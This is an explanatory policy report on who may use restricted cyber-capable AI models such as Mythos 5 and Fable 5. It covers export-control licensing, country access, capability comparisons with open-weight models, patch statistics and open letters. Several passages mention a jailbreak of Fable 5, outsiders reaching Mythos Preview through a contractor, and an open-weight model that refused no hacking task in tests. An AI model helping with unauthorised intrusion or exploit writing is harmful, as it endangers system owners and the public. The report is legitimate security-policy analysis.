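| Who receives the tool or uses the model | Controlled hacking tools | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under the June order |
|---|---|---|
| A private security firm in Brazil | No licence | Licence |
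| A bank in China | No licence for intrusion tools | Licence |
| Another private company in China | No licence for disclosure or incident response | Licence |
| A Chinese citizen at a private US firm, without a green card | No licence | Licence |
| A Chinese government agency | Licence | Licence |
| An Iranian citizen in the United States, without a green card | Licence | Licence |
| Any foreign firm that the seller knows will break into systems without permission | Licence | Licence |

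Eligibility for the exception depends mainly on what recipients will do with a tool, whom they work for and where they are. It also depends on a form of target authorisation: a company can't use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission. Citizenship matters much less. Citizens of a few embargoed countries are excluded, but a Chinese citizen at an American security firm can normally work with tools that the firm would need a licence to send to most Chinese companies.

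BIS gives an example of how much the recipient matters. An American company does not need a licence to train the incident responders of a private partner in a country such as China. If the company learns that a few local government officials will attend, along with consultants who work for that government, it does need one, even though the training and the country are the same.

This approach has its own weaknesses. Akin Gump calls the exception "a complex set of rules", and a small firm may need a lawyer to apply it. It also depends on sellers to judge their customers honestly, and a customer with a good cover story would give them no reason for suspicion. A model that can write new exploits on request might deserve stricter treatment than a single testing tool, but the department could have been stricter and still distinguished a bank's security team from a foreign army.

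R Street Institute argues that export controls can't work for software because they need physical chokepoints, such as a shipment with serial numbers that inspectors can trace. This is a good argument about programs people download, but it is weaker for a model like Fable 5, which runs only where Anthropic allows it and which Anthropic shut down worldwide by midnight.

### What nationality predicts

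Nationality is somewhat relevant to the danger Lutnick named. Foreign intelligence services find it easier to recruit or pressure their own citizens, and Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist with intelligence work. Asking more questions of applicants from a few countries, or of anyone who works for their governments, would have some basis.

"Foreign" is a much weaker category because it covers about 96% of the world's people. It groups a Canadian hospital's security team with Russian military intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, who briefly worked for the Trump administration, found it absurd that the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models.

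Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the earlier example are foreign, as are 80 of the 100 hostile ones. Foreigners are then nearly three times as likely as Americans to be hostile, an assumption generous to the government's side. The first, more lenient check would admit ten hostile people, eight of them foreign. Adding a ban on foreigners would keep out those eight, but also 5,624 honest people who had passed the check. Switching to the stricter check instead would keep out the same number of hostile people and turn away only 1,485 additional honest people.

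Some of the most dangerous people could also avoid the ban easily. The North Korean engineer whom KnowBe4 hired used a stolen American identity, so a nationality check would have counted him as American. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker, is Australian, so the June order would have covered him unless he had a green card. But he worked for an American defence contractor, and if that contractor had been on the approved list of 26 June, he would have regained access.

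Many of the honest people the order affected were doing work the US government wanted done. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the models could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. The 26 June letter helped those employees only with Mythos 5, although the jailbreak that worried the government was in Fable 5. Independent defenders were even more exposed to a rule like this, because most bug-bounty hunters live outside the United States, though the flaws they report are often in American companies' software.

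## Which countries' defenders get access, and on what grounds?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, all eleven partners it named were American. By December, a bug-bounty hunter in Nairobi could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of countries whose defenders it trusts, and it still reviews every application for its highest tier with the US government.

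### From eleven American partners to open applications

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among Anthropic's first partners for Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public*. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By mid-May, several US banks had access and Anthropic aimed to add European and British ones, according to Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026).

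Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the about 150 organisations it added on 2 June. A source told the *Financial Times* that they came from countries friendly to the United States and named 14 of the countries, which Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists. Eight are in Europe, and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. None is in Africa or Latin America, but the list was incomplete.

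Politics may not be the only influence on which countries' defenders get access. Anthropic was looking for organisations whose code many others rely on, and it estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few companies in poor countries write software used on that scale, so this criterion would favour rich countries even if Anthropic trusted every country equally.

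| When in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| April | Eleven American partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | The same, plus about 150 invited organisations once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 12 June | Some early members kept Mythos Preview, but nobody could use Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies regained Mythos 5 |
| September | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 |
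| Autumn | CERT-In, India's national response team, was testing Mythos |
| 2 December | Organisations in supported countries could apply for any tier, and individuals for the lowest |

### What governments asked for and received

Japan got access quickly, with help from Washington. In May, officials from its three largest banks met the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, in Japan. The US side signalled that it would look favourably on giving them Mythos, and the Japanese government had also requested access, according to *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*. On 2 June, Japan's finance minister said that the government and several financial institutions were among those newly given access (Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* reported that the digital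 minister welcomed "the expanded access for like-minded nations". Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, but according to the same article, the government didn't disclose whether any company outside finance had access.

The EU waited longer for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the European Commission its new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Commission officials then arranged to visit San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Anthropic offered ENISA access soon afterwards, but the two still had to agree on security terms, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers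 ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

The US order of 12 June interrupted those talks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept the preview while ENISA was cut off. ENISA had probably been invited but not yet given access, since the Commission said on 1 July that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

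In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that ENISA had received Mythos 5, three months after selected partners. ENISA can use the model only for defence. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, was already out by then, but ENISA didn't have it. Neither did the UK's institute, despite its early start, according to an insider cited by Techzine.

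India's government and Indian companies both sought access to Anthropic's Mythos. In April, payment firms including Razorpay and Paytm's parent company pressed Anthropic to let them test their own systems with the model (Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026)). India was on the source's list of countries in the June expansion, but its government was still negotiating in July. Its IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said officials were testing critical code with other models that were "60-70% as capable as Mythos" (Gupta's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026)). He didn't explain how this was measured. By autumn, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, was using Mythos on limited data in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026).

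Rwanda, a low-income country, signed a different kind of agreement in February, a three-year memorandum with Anthropic covering health, education and public services (MINICT's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*). Government developers get Claude, Anthropic credits for using it, and training. The memorandum predates Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, so it couldn't have covered that model, and neither side seems to have announced a request for Mythos since. Other low-income countries may have asked privately, but there seems to be no public case of one receiving early access.

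### The US government's part

About three weeks after the April launch, an unnamed US official said the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The official was worried about misuse and about computing power, because more users might slow the service for federal agencies such as the National Security Agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Limited computing power could therefore delay access even for a foreign hospital that everybody trusted. In June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic went ahead with a larger expansion.

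The US government also continued to influence who got access after its export order ended. Gupta wrote in July that Washington had lifted export restrictions on Fable 5 but kept them on Mythos 5, whereas Sobhan quotes Anthropic's announcement that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions on both models. These accounts are compatible if Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 but still gave it only to organisations that Washington had approved. Techzine describes the arrangement similarly.

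In August, Anthropic was still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". The October rules extended this collaboration to Specialized Access, the tier for testing systems such as power grids. Anthropic said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible in the United States and abroad. Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for current models, so organisations from the countries in the June expansion kept their advantage over new applicants.

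OpenAI has also limited a release at the government's request. On 26 June, the day the Commerce Department let some US companies use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners and postponed the full public launch (Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." That month President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI companies to offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

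OpenAI could in principle have refused, since this was a request and the framework in the executive order was voluntary. But the government had just forced Anthropic to shut down two models. A request is also harder to contest than an order, because a foreign company without access to GPT-5.6 couldn't easily sue over a decision OpenAI had made.

Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes that siding with a superpower doesn't guarantee a country access to the best models in a crisis. ENISA's wait for access supports this, since most EU countries are US allies.

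### Compulsion, diversion and China's reporting rule

In October, Anthropic listed reasons for refusing an organisation access, but it has since removed the list. Three of the reasons concerned where the organisation works: the legal and regulatory environment, the risk of diversion and the risk of compelled access. Diversion would include a member reselling its access or passing exploits to an army. Compelled access would mean a government ordering a member to hand over its login, its exploits or the flaws it had found. Anthropic didn't name any countries or explain how it weighed these risks.

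A Chinese law closely matches the concern about compulsion. Since September 2021, companies that provide network products in China have had to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Few companies can fix a serious flaw that fast, so the ministry often learns of flaws that attackers could still use. The law also bars people from sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

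*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) traces how these reports can reach bodies that work with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Companies that find flaws in other people's products also face government pressure. In late 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer found the Log4Shell flaw, which affected software around the world, and reported it to the project that maintained the code. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company hadn't told the ministry promptly.

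If Anthropic gave Mythos to an honest Chinese router maker and the company found 50 serious flaws in its own products, Chinese law would require it to report all 50 to the state within two days, perhaps months before its customers had installed patches. Background checks on the company's staff would not prevent this, so Anthropic has good reason to consider the laws that bind an applicant as well as the applicant itself.

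However, where a company is based doesn't reliably show whether this law applies. An American or German manufacturer that sells network equipment in China may also have to report the equipment's flaws there. It would make more sense to ask every applicant which governments it must report flaws to.

Democracies also have laws that compel companies to help the state or hand over information. The table compares a few of them with China's rule.

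| Law | What a company may have to provide | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| China's 2021 vulnerability rule | Flaws in its network products, within two days | No court approval |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A warning about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, within 24 hours | National teams can delay sharing the details |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Technical help with surveillance | A judicial commissioner reviews the most intrusive orders |
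| US CLOUD Act | Customer data that a US provider controls, wherever it is stored | Usually a judge's warrant for the contents of messages |

The EU's reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is the closest to China's, but it covers far fewer flaws. A company that finds a flaw with Mythos must report it only if attackers are already using it. The British and American laws mostly work through individual orders, which a company can sometimes challenge. These substantial differences justify more caution about China. But British orders can be secret, and in 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users after the government reportedly demanded access to encrypted backups.

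Foreign defenders have a similar worry about the United States. If an Indian bank's prompts describe flaws it hasn't fixed, a US court could order an American AI company to hand over those prompts. India has pushed for Anthropic's models to run on servers inside the country, partly because of concerns about jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting might reduce some risks, but the CLOUD Act covers data that an American provider controls abroad. The Atlantic Council makes a similar point about export controls, which generally depend on the company and the technology rather than the server's location.

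Diversion doesn't depend on a country's form of government either. The US National Security Agency kept a Windows exploit secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. A month later, malware called WannaCry used the exploit to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. The outsiders who gained access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors, not through a foreign member.

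### Obstacles unrelated to a team's conduct

Defenders in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can't apply, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models there. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also barred companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China. One reason it gave is that those governments can make companies share data or cooperate with intelligence services. The rule would cover a hospital-software firm in Singapore that is majority-owned by a Chinese company, even if the firm had never sent any data to China.

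US sanctions on Iran exempt some everyday communication tools, including antivirus software, but technology companies often refuse Iranian users anyway because a mistake could bring a large fine. An AI company has even more reason to refuse them access to a model that can write exploits.

An applicant in a supported country still has to prove that its organisation exists, ideally through a public registry. In Britain, anyone can look up a company online for free. Elsewhere, a search may require a fee, a local account or a visit to an office, so an AI company in California may struggle to verify an honest firm. The firm's staff may also have documents that the identity-checking software can't read.

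Certificates are expensive relative to pay in many countries. OffSec, which runs the widely recognised OSCP exam in penetration testing, charged $1,749 in 2025 for a course and one exam attempt. That is about 40% of median monthly full-time pay in Britain. Large Indian IT companies typically start graduates on about 350,000 rupees a year, or roughly $330 a month, so the package costs more than five months' pay. In Rwanda, where income per person is about $1,000 a year, it costs 21 months of average income, though security specialists earn more.

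A small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a CVE credit in its name, an accreditation, or two certified testers. Certifying two testers costs about $3,500 in total. Accreditation from CREST requires an assessment of the firm and annual fees. A CVE credit requires finding a flaw but has no fee, so it is the fairest of these routes for a skilled firm with little money.

### Two response teams with the same skills

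Suppose Britain and Rwanda each have an equally skilled, ten-person national response team, and both teams apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access as government red teams. Neither has to buy certificates, because Anthropic also accepts a redacted report of an internal test.

The teams can therefore meet the same written requirements at little cost, but an internal report is hard for Anthropic to check. The British team can easily add certificates or talks at well-known conferences, while the Rwandan team might have to pay $3,500 for two certificates, or for flights and visas to attend the conferences. Both must also pay for the required security controls, which take a larger share of the Rwandan team's budget.

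The country-related grounds are harder to apply. In 2021, a group of news organisations identified Rwanda as a likely customer for NSO Group's Pegasus spyware, which Rwanda denied using. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a government suspected of spying on critics would divert a tool for writing exploits. But the June expansion included organisations in Spain, according to the *Financial Times* source. In 2022, after researchers found Pegasus on Catalan phones, Spain's intelligence chief reportedly acknowledged that her agency had spied on Catalan independence supporters with court approval.

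Britain doesn't clearly pass this test either. Its National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that hacks foreign systems. Colleagues elsewhere in GCHQ could ask the centre's defenders for an exploit, so the government wouldn't need to compel them to share it. Britain's courts and oversight bodies are stronger than Rwanda's, which is a fair reason to treat the two countries differently, but they exist mainly to prevent unlawful surveillance and wouldn't stop GCHQ from using an exploit lawfully.

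The gap would probably widen if both teams then applied for Specialized Access to test their power grids. The US government shares intelligence with Britain, but in February 2025 it sanctioned a Rwandan minister over the war in eastern Congo. US officials would find that dispute hard to ignore, even though a reviewer could learn nothing from it about whether engineers in Kigali can safely test a power grid.

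### Attacks and software cross borders

The security case for caution is that any new member could leak an exploit. Anthropic can close the member's account, but it can't recall an exploit that has already been copied. It is also less likely to be able to investigate a leak, or to see anyone prosecuted for it, in a country whose police and courts don't cooperate with American ones. These are good reasons to start with a small group and to demand more from applicants in countries where legal help is unlikely.

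But weakly defended organisations in one country can endanger organisations in others. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by a small Ukrainian company. The malware spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, among others, and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. Better security at the Ukrainian company might have spared companies in Denmark and the United States much of that loss.

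Countries without access benefit when Apple or Microsoft repairs software they use. But The Next Web reported that by 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched only 14% of the more than 10,000 serious flaws Mythos had found. The early members also had little reason to examine a Rwandan tax portal or a Kenyan bank's payment system. Local defenders have to find the flaws in those systems themselves, while attackers who can rent a strong model don't have to wait for their government to negotiate access.

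## Does restricting access protect more than it costs?

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos probably gave defenders a head start of five to seven months in writing exploits, and a much smaller one in finding flaws. Defenders used only part of this head start. By November 2026, open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The harm to people without access is harder to judge, because the evidence is a few individual cases.

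The argument for restriction depends on four claims:

1. The restricted model can do things that public models can't.
2. Attackers can't soon get the same abilities elsewhere.
3. Vetted defenders use the time to fix flaws.
4. People without access benefit from those fixes.

The claims also affect how much honest researchers lose when access is restricted. If a restricted model were no better than public ones, keeping it from attackers would protect nobody, but researchers without access wouldn't lose much either.

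### Is the restricted model really better?

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence up to 11 June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It looked separately at finding flaws and at writing exploits for known flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen exploit tests into one score. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

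In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than that trend predicted. The internet company Cloudflare tried several models on its own systems, and some of the others found the same bugs as Mythos Preview but couldn't turn them into working exploits, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

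The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted serious published vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* tested this in April. Vidoc, which sells security software, gave two public models files containing flaws that Mythos had found. Each model first split the file into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. Vidoc ran each test three times.

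| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD (operating system) | Found 3 times | Found 3 times |
| Botan (encryption library) | Found 3 times | Found 3 times |
| OpenBSD (operating system) | Found 3 times | Never found |
| FFmpeg (video software) | Partial result | Partial result |
| wolfSSL (encryption library) | Partial result | Partial result |

In the wolfSSL case, the closest attempt spotted a missing check in the right place but misunderstood what an attacker could do with it.

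Vidoc's test was easier than a real search because Vidoc told the models which file to examine. Scanning one file cost less than $30, so scanning a project with 10,000 files could cost up to $300,000. Vidoc also didn't try to reproduce the exploit that Mythos had written for FreeBSD. AISLE, another security company, made its test even easier by showing models only the relevant snippets of code, and all eight spotted the FreeBSD bug, according to The Decoder.

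The curl project was a harder test for Mythos Preview, since its developers had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos reported five flaws, but only one was real, and its severity was low. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

Mythos was therefore clearly ahead in writing exploits but may not have been far ahead in finding flaws. The two skills are connected because a model can confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Epoch AI thinks this is why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than older models. Cloudflare still had to sort through many false alarms in code in languages such as C.

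### How long before attackers catch up?

Attackers can run open-weight models without any vetting, so the value of restricting access depends on how far those models lag behind restricted ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks that test particular skills as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

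Open-weight models were also cheaper. One long attempt at attacking a network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2.

AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the recent jump by Mythos Preview. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since done so. Moonshot released it in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks that are better defended than the earlier ones.

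On one network, Kimi completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi didn't refuse any task and that each successful attack cost about $42.

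Attackers without a stolen or borrowed account had to wait about five months after the release of Mythos 5 for an open-weight model of similar ability. The wait was about seven months if counted from April, when Glasswing members received the slightly weaker Mythos Preview.

That head start is now over for abilities at the level of Mythos 5. An AI company that refuses to let a bug-bounty hunter write exploits with a model at that level no longer keeps the ability from attackers who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro still takes some money and skill. The earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, and a model that large needs powerful servers.

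Restricting the strongest models still makes a difference. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network, but Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can break into Zero Energy will probably appear in the first half of 2027.

### How many flaws have defenders fixed?

A head start protects people only if defenders use it to fix software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models find in open-source projects.

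| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three a day. Many reports were still new in November, so the patched share will probably rise. Some reported flaws aren't real, and maintainers will choose not to fix some others.

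The Next Web's figure of 14% patched by late May is probably a share of fewer than 10,000 flaws, since 14% of 10,000 would be 1,400 patches.

Anthropic's main bottleneck is human review. Six outside security firms check the findings. By November they had examined 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those as real, leaving 31,590 without outside review. Anthropic also hadn't yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacked the capacity.

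*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, is more critical. It counts only 217 fixes by November, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. That broader count had reached 421 by early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it grew by about 200 in two months.

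VulnCheck also noted that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and concluded that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic waited to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. Other people do sometimes find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. According to VulnCheck, AISLE found one in the encryption software OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

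Maintainers are a second bottleneck. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanning service, and it sent nearly 5,000 reports without human review at the projects' request. Of the 34 reports that curl's developers had published, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, and nine were still pending. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

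Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, which checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He is reporting on his own service, but the figures suggest that maintainers fix a larger share of flaws when they receive fewer and better reports.

These totals leave out what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The large rise in published vulnerabilities in April and May suggests that big companies were fixing many flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Many open-source projects lack the staff that large companies have to act on such results.

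Slow repairs use up much of a head start. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers do, and it takes four months after finding a flaw to protect most users. When attackers get the model, most users will be protected only against the flaws found in the first two months. If repairs took two months, they would be protected against those found in the first four.

The bottlenecks also affect how much harm it does to exclude someone. Giving one more bug hunter access to Mythos would do little for curl, which already has more reports than it can handle. Excluding a maintainer who could use the model to write patches would do more harm. So would excluding a company's only security engineer, because nobody else is likely to examine that company's private code.

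### Do the fixes reach people without access?

A patch for open-source software helps everyone who installs it, including people who will never use Mythos. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, even if few users have installed it. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that installs updates slowly may be in more danger just after a fix is released than before.

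People without access can also benefit from warnings. At first, Glasswing members had to keep their discoveries confidential. An Anthropic spokesperson said the members had requested this. Critics objected that the confidentiality requirement left smaller organisations exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no organisation should be contractually banned from warning others about urgent risks.

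Anthropic changed the agreements before it expanded Glasswing in June. According to Computing, members may now share what they find with other companies' security teams, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure practices. The new terms don't appear to require sharing, so a bank that finds a flaw in a product its competitors also use could tell the maker and not warn the competitors.

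Anthropic also shares what Mythos 5 produces through output-limited tools, which let business customers have the model scan their code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security. The tools and credits help organisations that can afford the scans or maintain open-source code, but they do less for a Kenyan bank that wrote its own payment system and can't pay for scans.

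### The open letter against the June order

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a US government order, and security experts protested that this hurt defenders more than attackers. In the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order.

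The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but "not uniquely good". They argued that GPT-5.5, older Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the government. They added that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders. If the government did regulate models, they wanted it to rely on scientific evaluations, make rules democratically, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety required.

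Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported that more than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June. SC Media later reported over 100. Corsummit (2026), a little-known website, reported more than 300, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, but no other source seems to confirm that number. The signatures show that many experts opposed the order, but they are weak evidence about its effects because almost none of the signatories had seen the research behind it.

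Two of the signatories' arguments are in tension. If other models could do the same work, defenders could switch to them and would lose little when Fable 5 became unavailable. If Fable 5 was much better, losing it hurt defenders, but giving everyone access would also have helped attackers more.

Stamos partly resolved this by distinguishing between the models. He told Axios that Fable 5 could write a proof of concept for a particular flaw but couldn't search the entire Linux kernel for security bugs. Only the Mythos models, which Anthropic already reserved for vetted defenders, could turn proofs of concept into fully automatic attacks. On that view, the order deprived ordinary defenders of a useful tool and vetted defenders of a powerful one, while attackers lost little.

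This is a good argument against the June order but a weaker one against trusted access programmes, which let at least some defenders keep the model. Stamos also described defenders as being in a race to fix bugs, so a lead of a few months would be useful to them.

AISI makes the case for delay by describing the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best models can act. Delay also helps organisations that adapt slowly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of releasing dangerous models openly, who points out that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

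The critics' best answer is that vetting slows defenders too. If a hospital's security firm spends three months applying for access, it loses half of the six-month head start.

### Evidence of harm and misuse

Restrictions hindered defenders most clearly at Hugging Face, whose staff had to switch to an open-weight model to analyse the July break-in. The AppSec Santa newsletter's writer lost a few hours waiting for Anthropic's approval. Neither case shows that a patch came late or that a researcher couldn't reproduce a flaw.

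Any harm to security from restricting access would be hard to see. A researcher who misses a flaw because a model refused to help has nothing to report, and if an attacker later uses the flaw, the attack won't show why it hadn't been fixed. An AI company also knows little about what the honest applicants it turned away would have found. Security firms without access may lose clients to firms that have it, but this doesn't necessarily make the clients less secure.

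The best-known misuse of a restricted model is a Discord group's use of Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic had not vetted its members for Glasswing. Peter Williams's sale of exploit components to a Russian broker shows that a trusted insider can do serious damage, but it happened before these programmes existed.

VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number may also be low because Anthropic reported the flaws privately and maintainers fixed many before attackers learned of them, which is how restriction is supposed to work.

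To help determine whether restrictions do more good than harm, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish how many vetted accounts they have closed for misuse, and how quickly approved and refused applicants fixed similar flaws. The 18-day order in June also allows a comparison. If losing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 slowed defenders down, teams that relied on those models should have fixed fewer flaws in late June than similar teams that used other models or kept Mythos Preview. However, 18 days of data would probably reveal only a large effect.

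## Who should make the decision, and what could replace it?

Anthropic and OpenAI are probably better placed than anyone else to decide quickly who gets access to their models. But they have a financial interest in the decisions, and applicants they refuse can't appeal to anyone else. A government, a professional body or a network of vetted members could do part of the job, though each has conflicts of interest too. For some security work, an AI company could check the code or system involved and rely less on who the user is.

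### Four possible deciders

| | AI company | Government licensing body | Professional body | Vouching by members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and sees how members use it | Has criminal and intelligence records | Can test skill | Know each other's work first-hand |
| Conflict of interest | Sells access and competes with some applicants | May want exploits for its own spies | Takes fees from firms it judges | Friendships and rivalries |
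| Reach across borders | Wherever it offers the model | Weak abroad | International, but sanctions apply | Depends on personal contacts |
| Speed | Days to weeks | Probably weeks or months | Slow at first, then quick to check | Potentially days |
| Accountability | Mostly its own terms | Courts and elected politicians, with exceptions for national security | Complaints procedures | Members could lose their own access |

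AI companies know what their models can do and can close an account within minutes. They know much less about applicants, especially in countries where they have no staff. They earn money from the customers they approve, but a scandal would cost them some. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, so it may have to review applications from firms that sell rival scanners. No public evidence suggests that it has refused a firm for competing with it, but it doesn't publish its refusals, so such a case could easily stay hidden.

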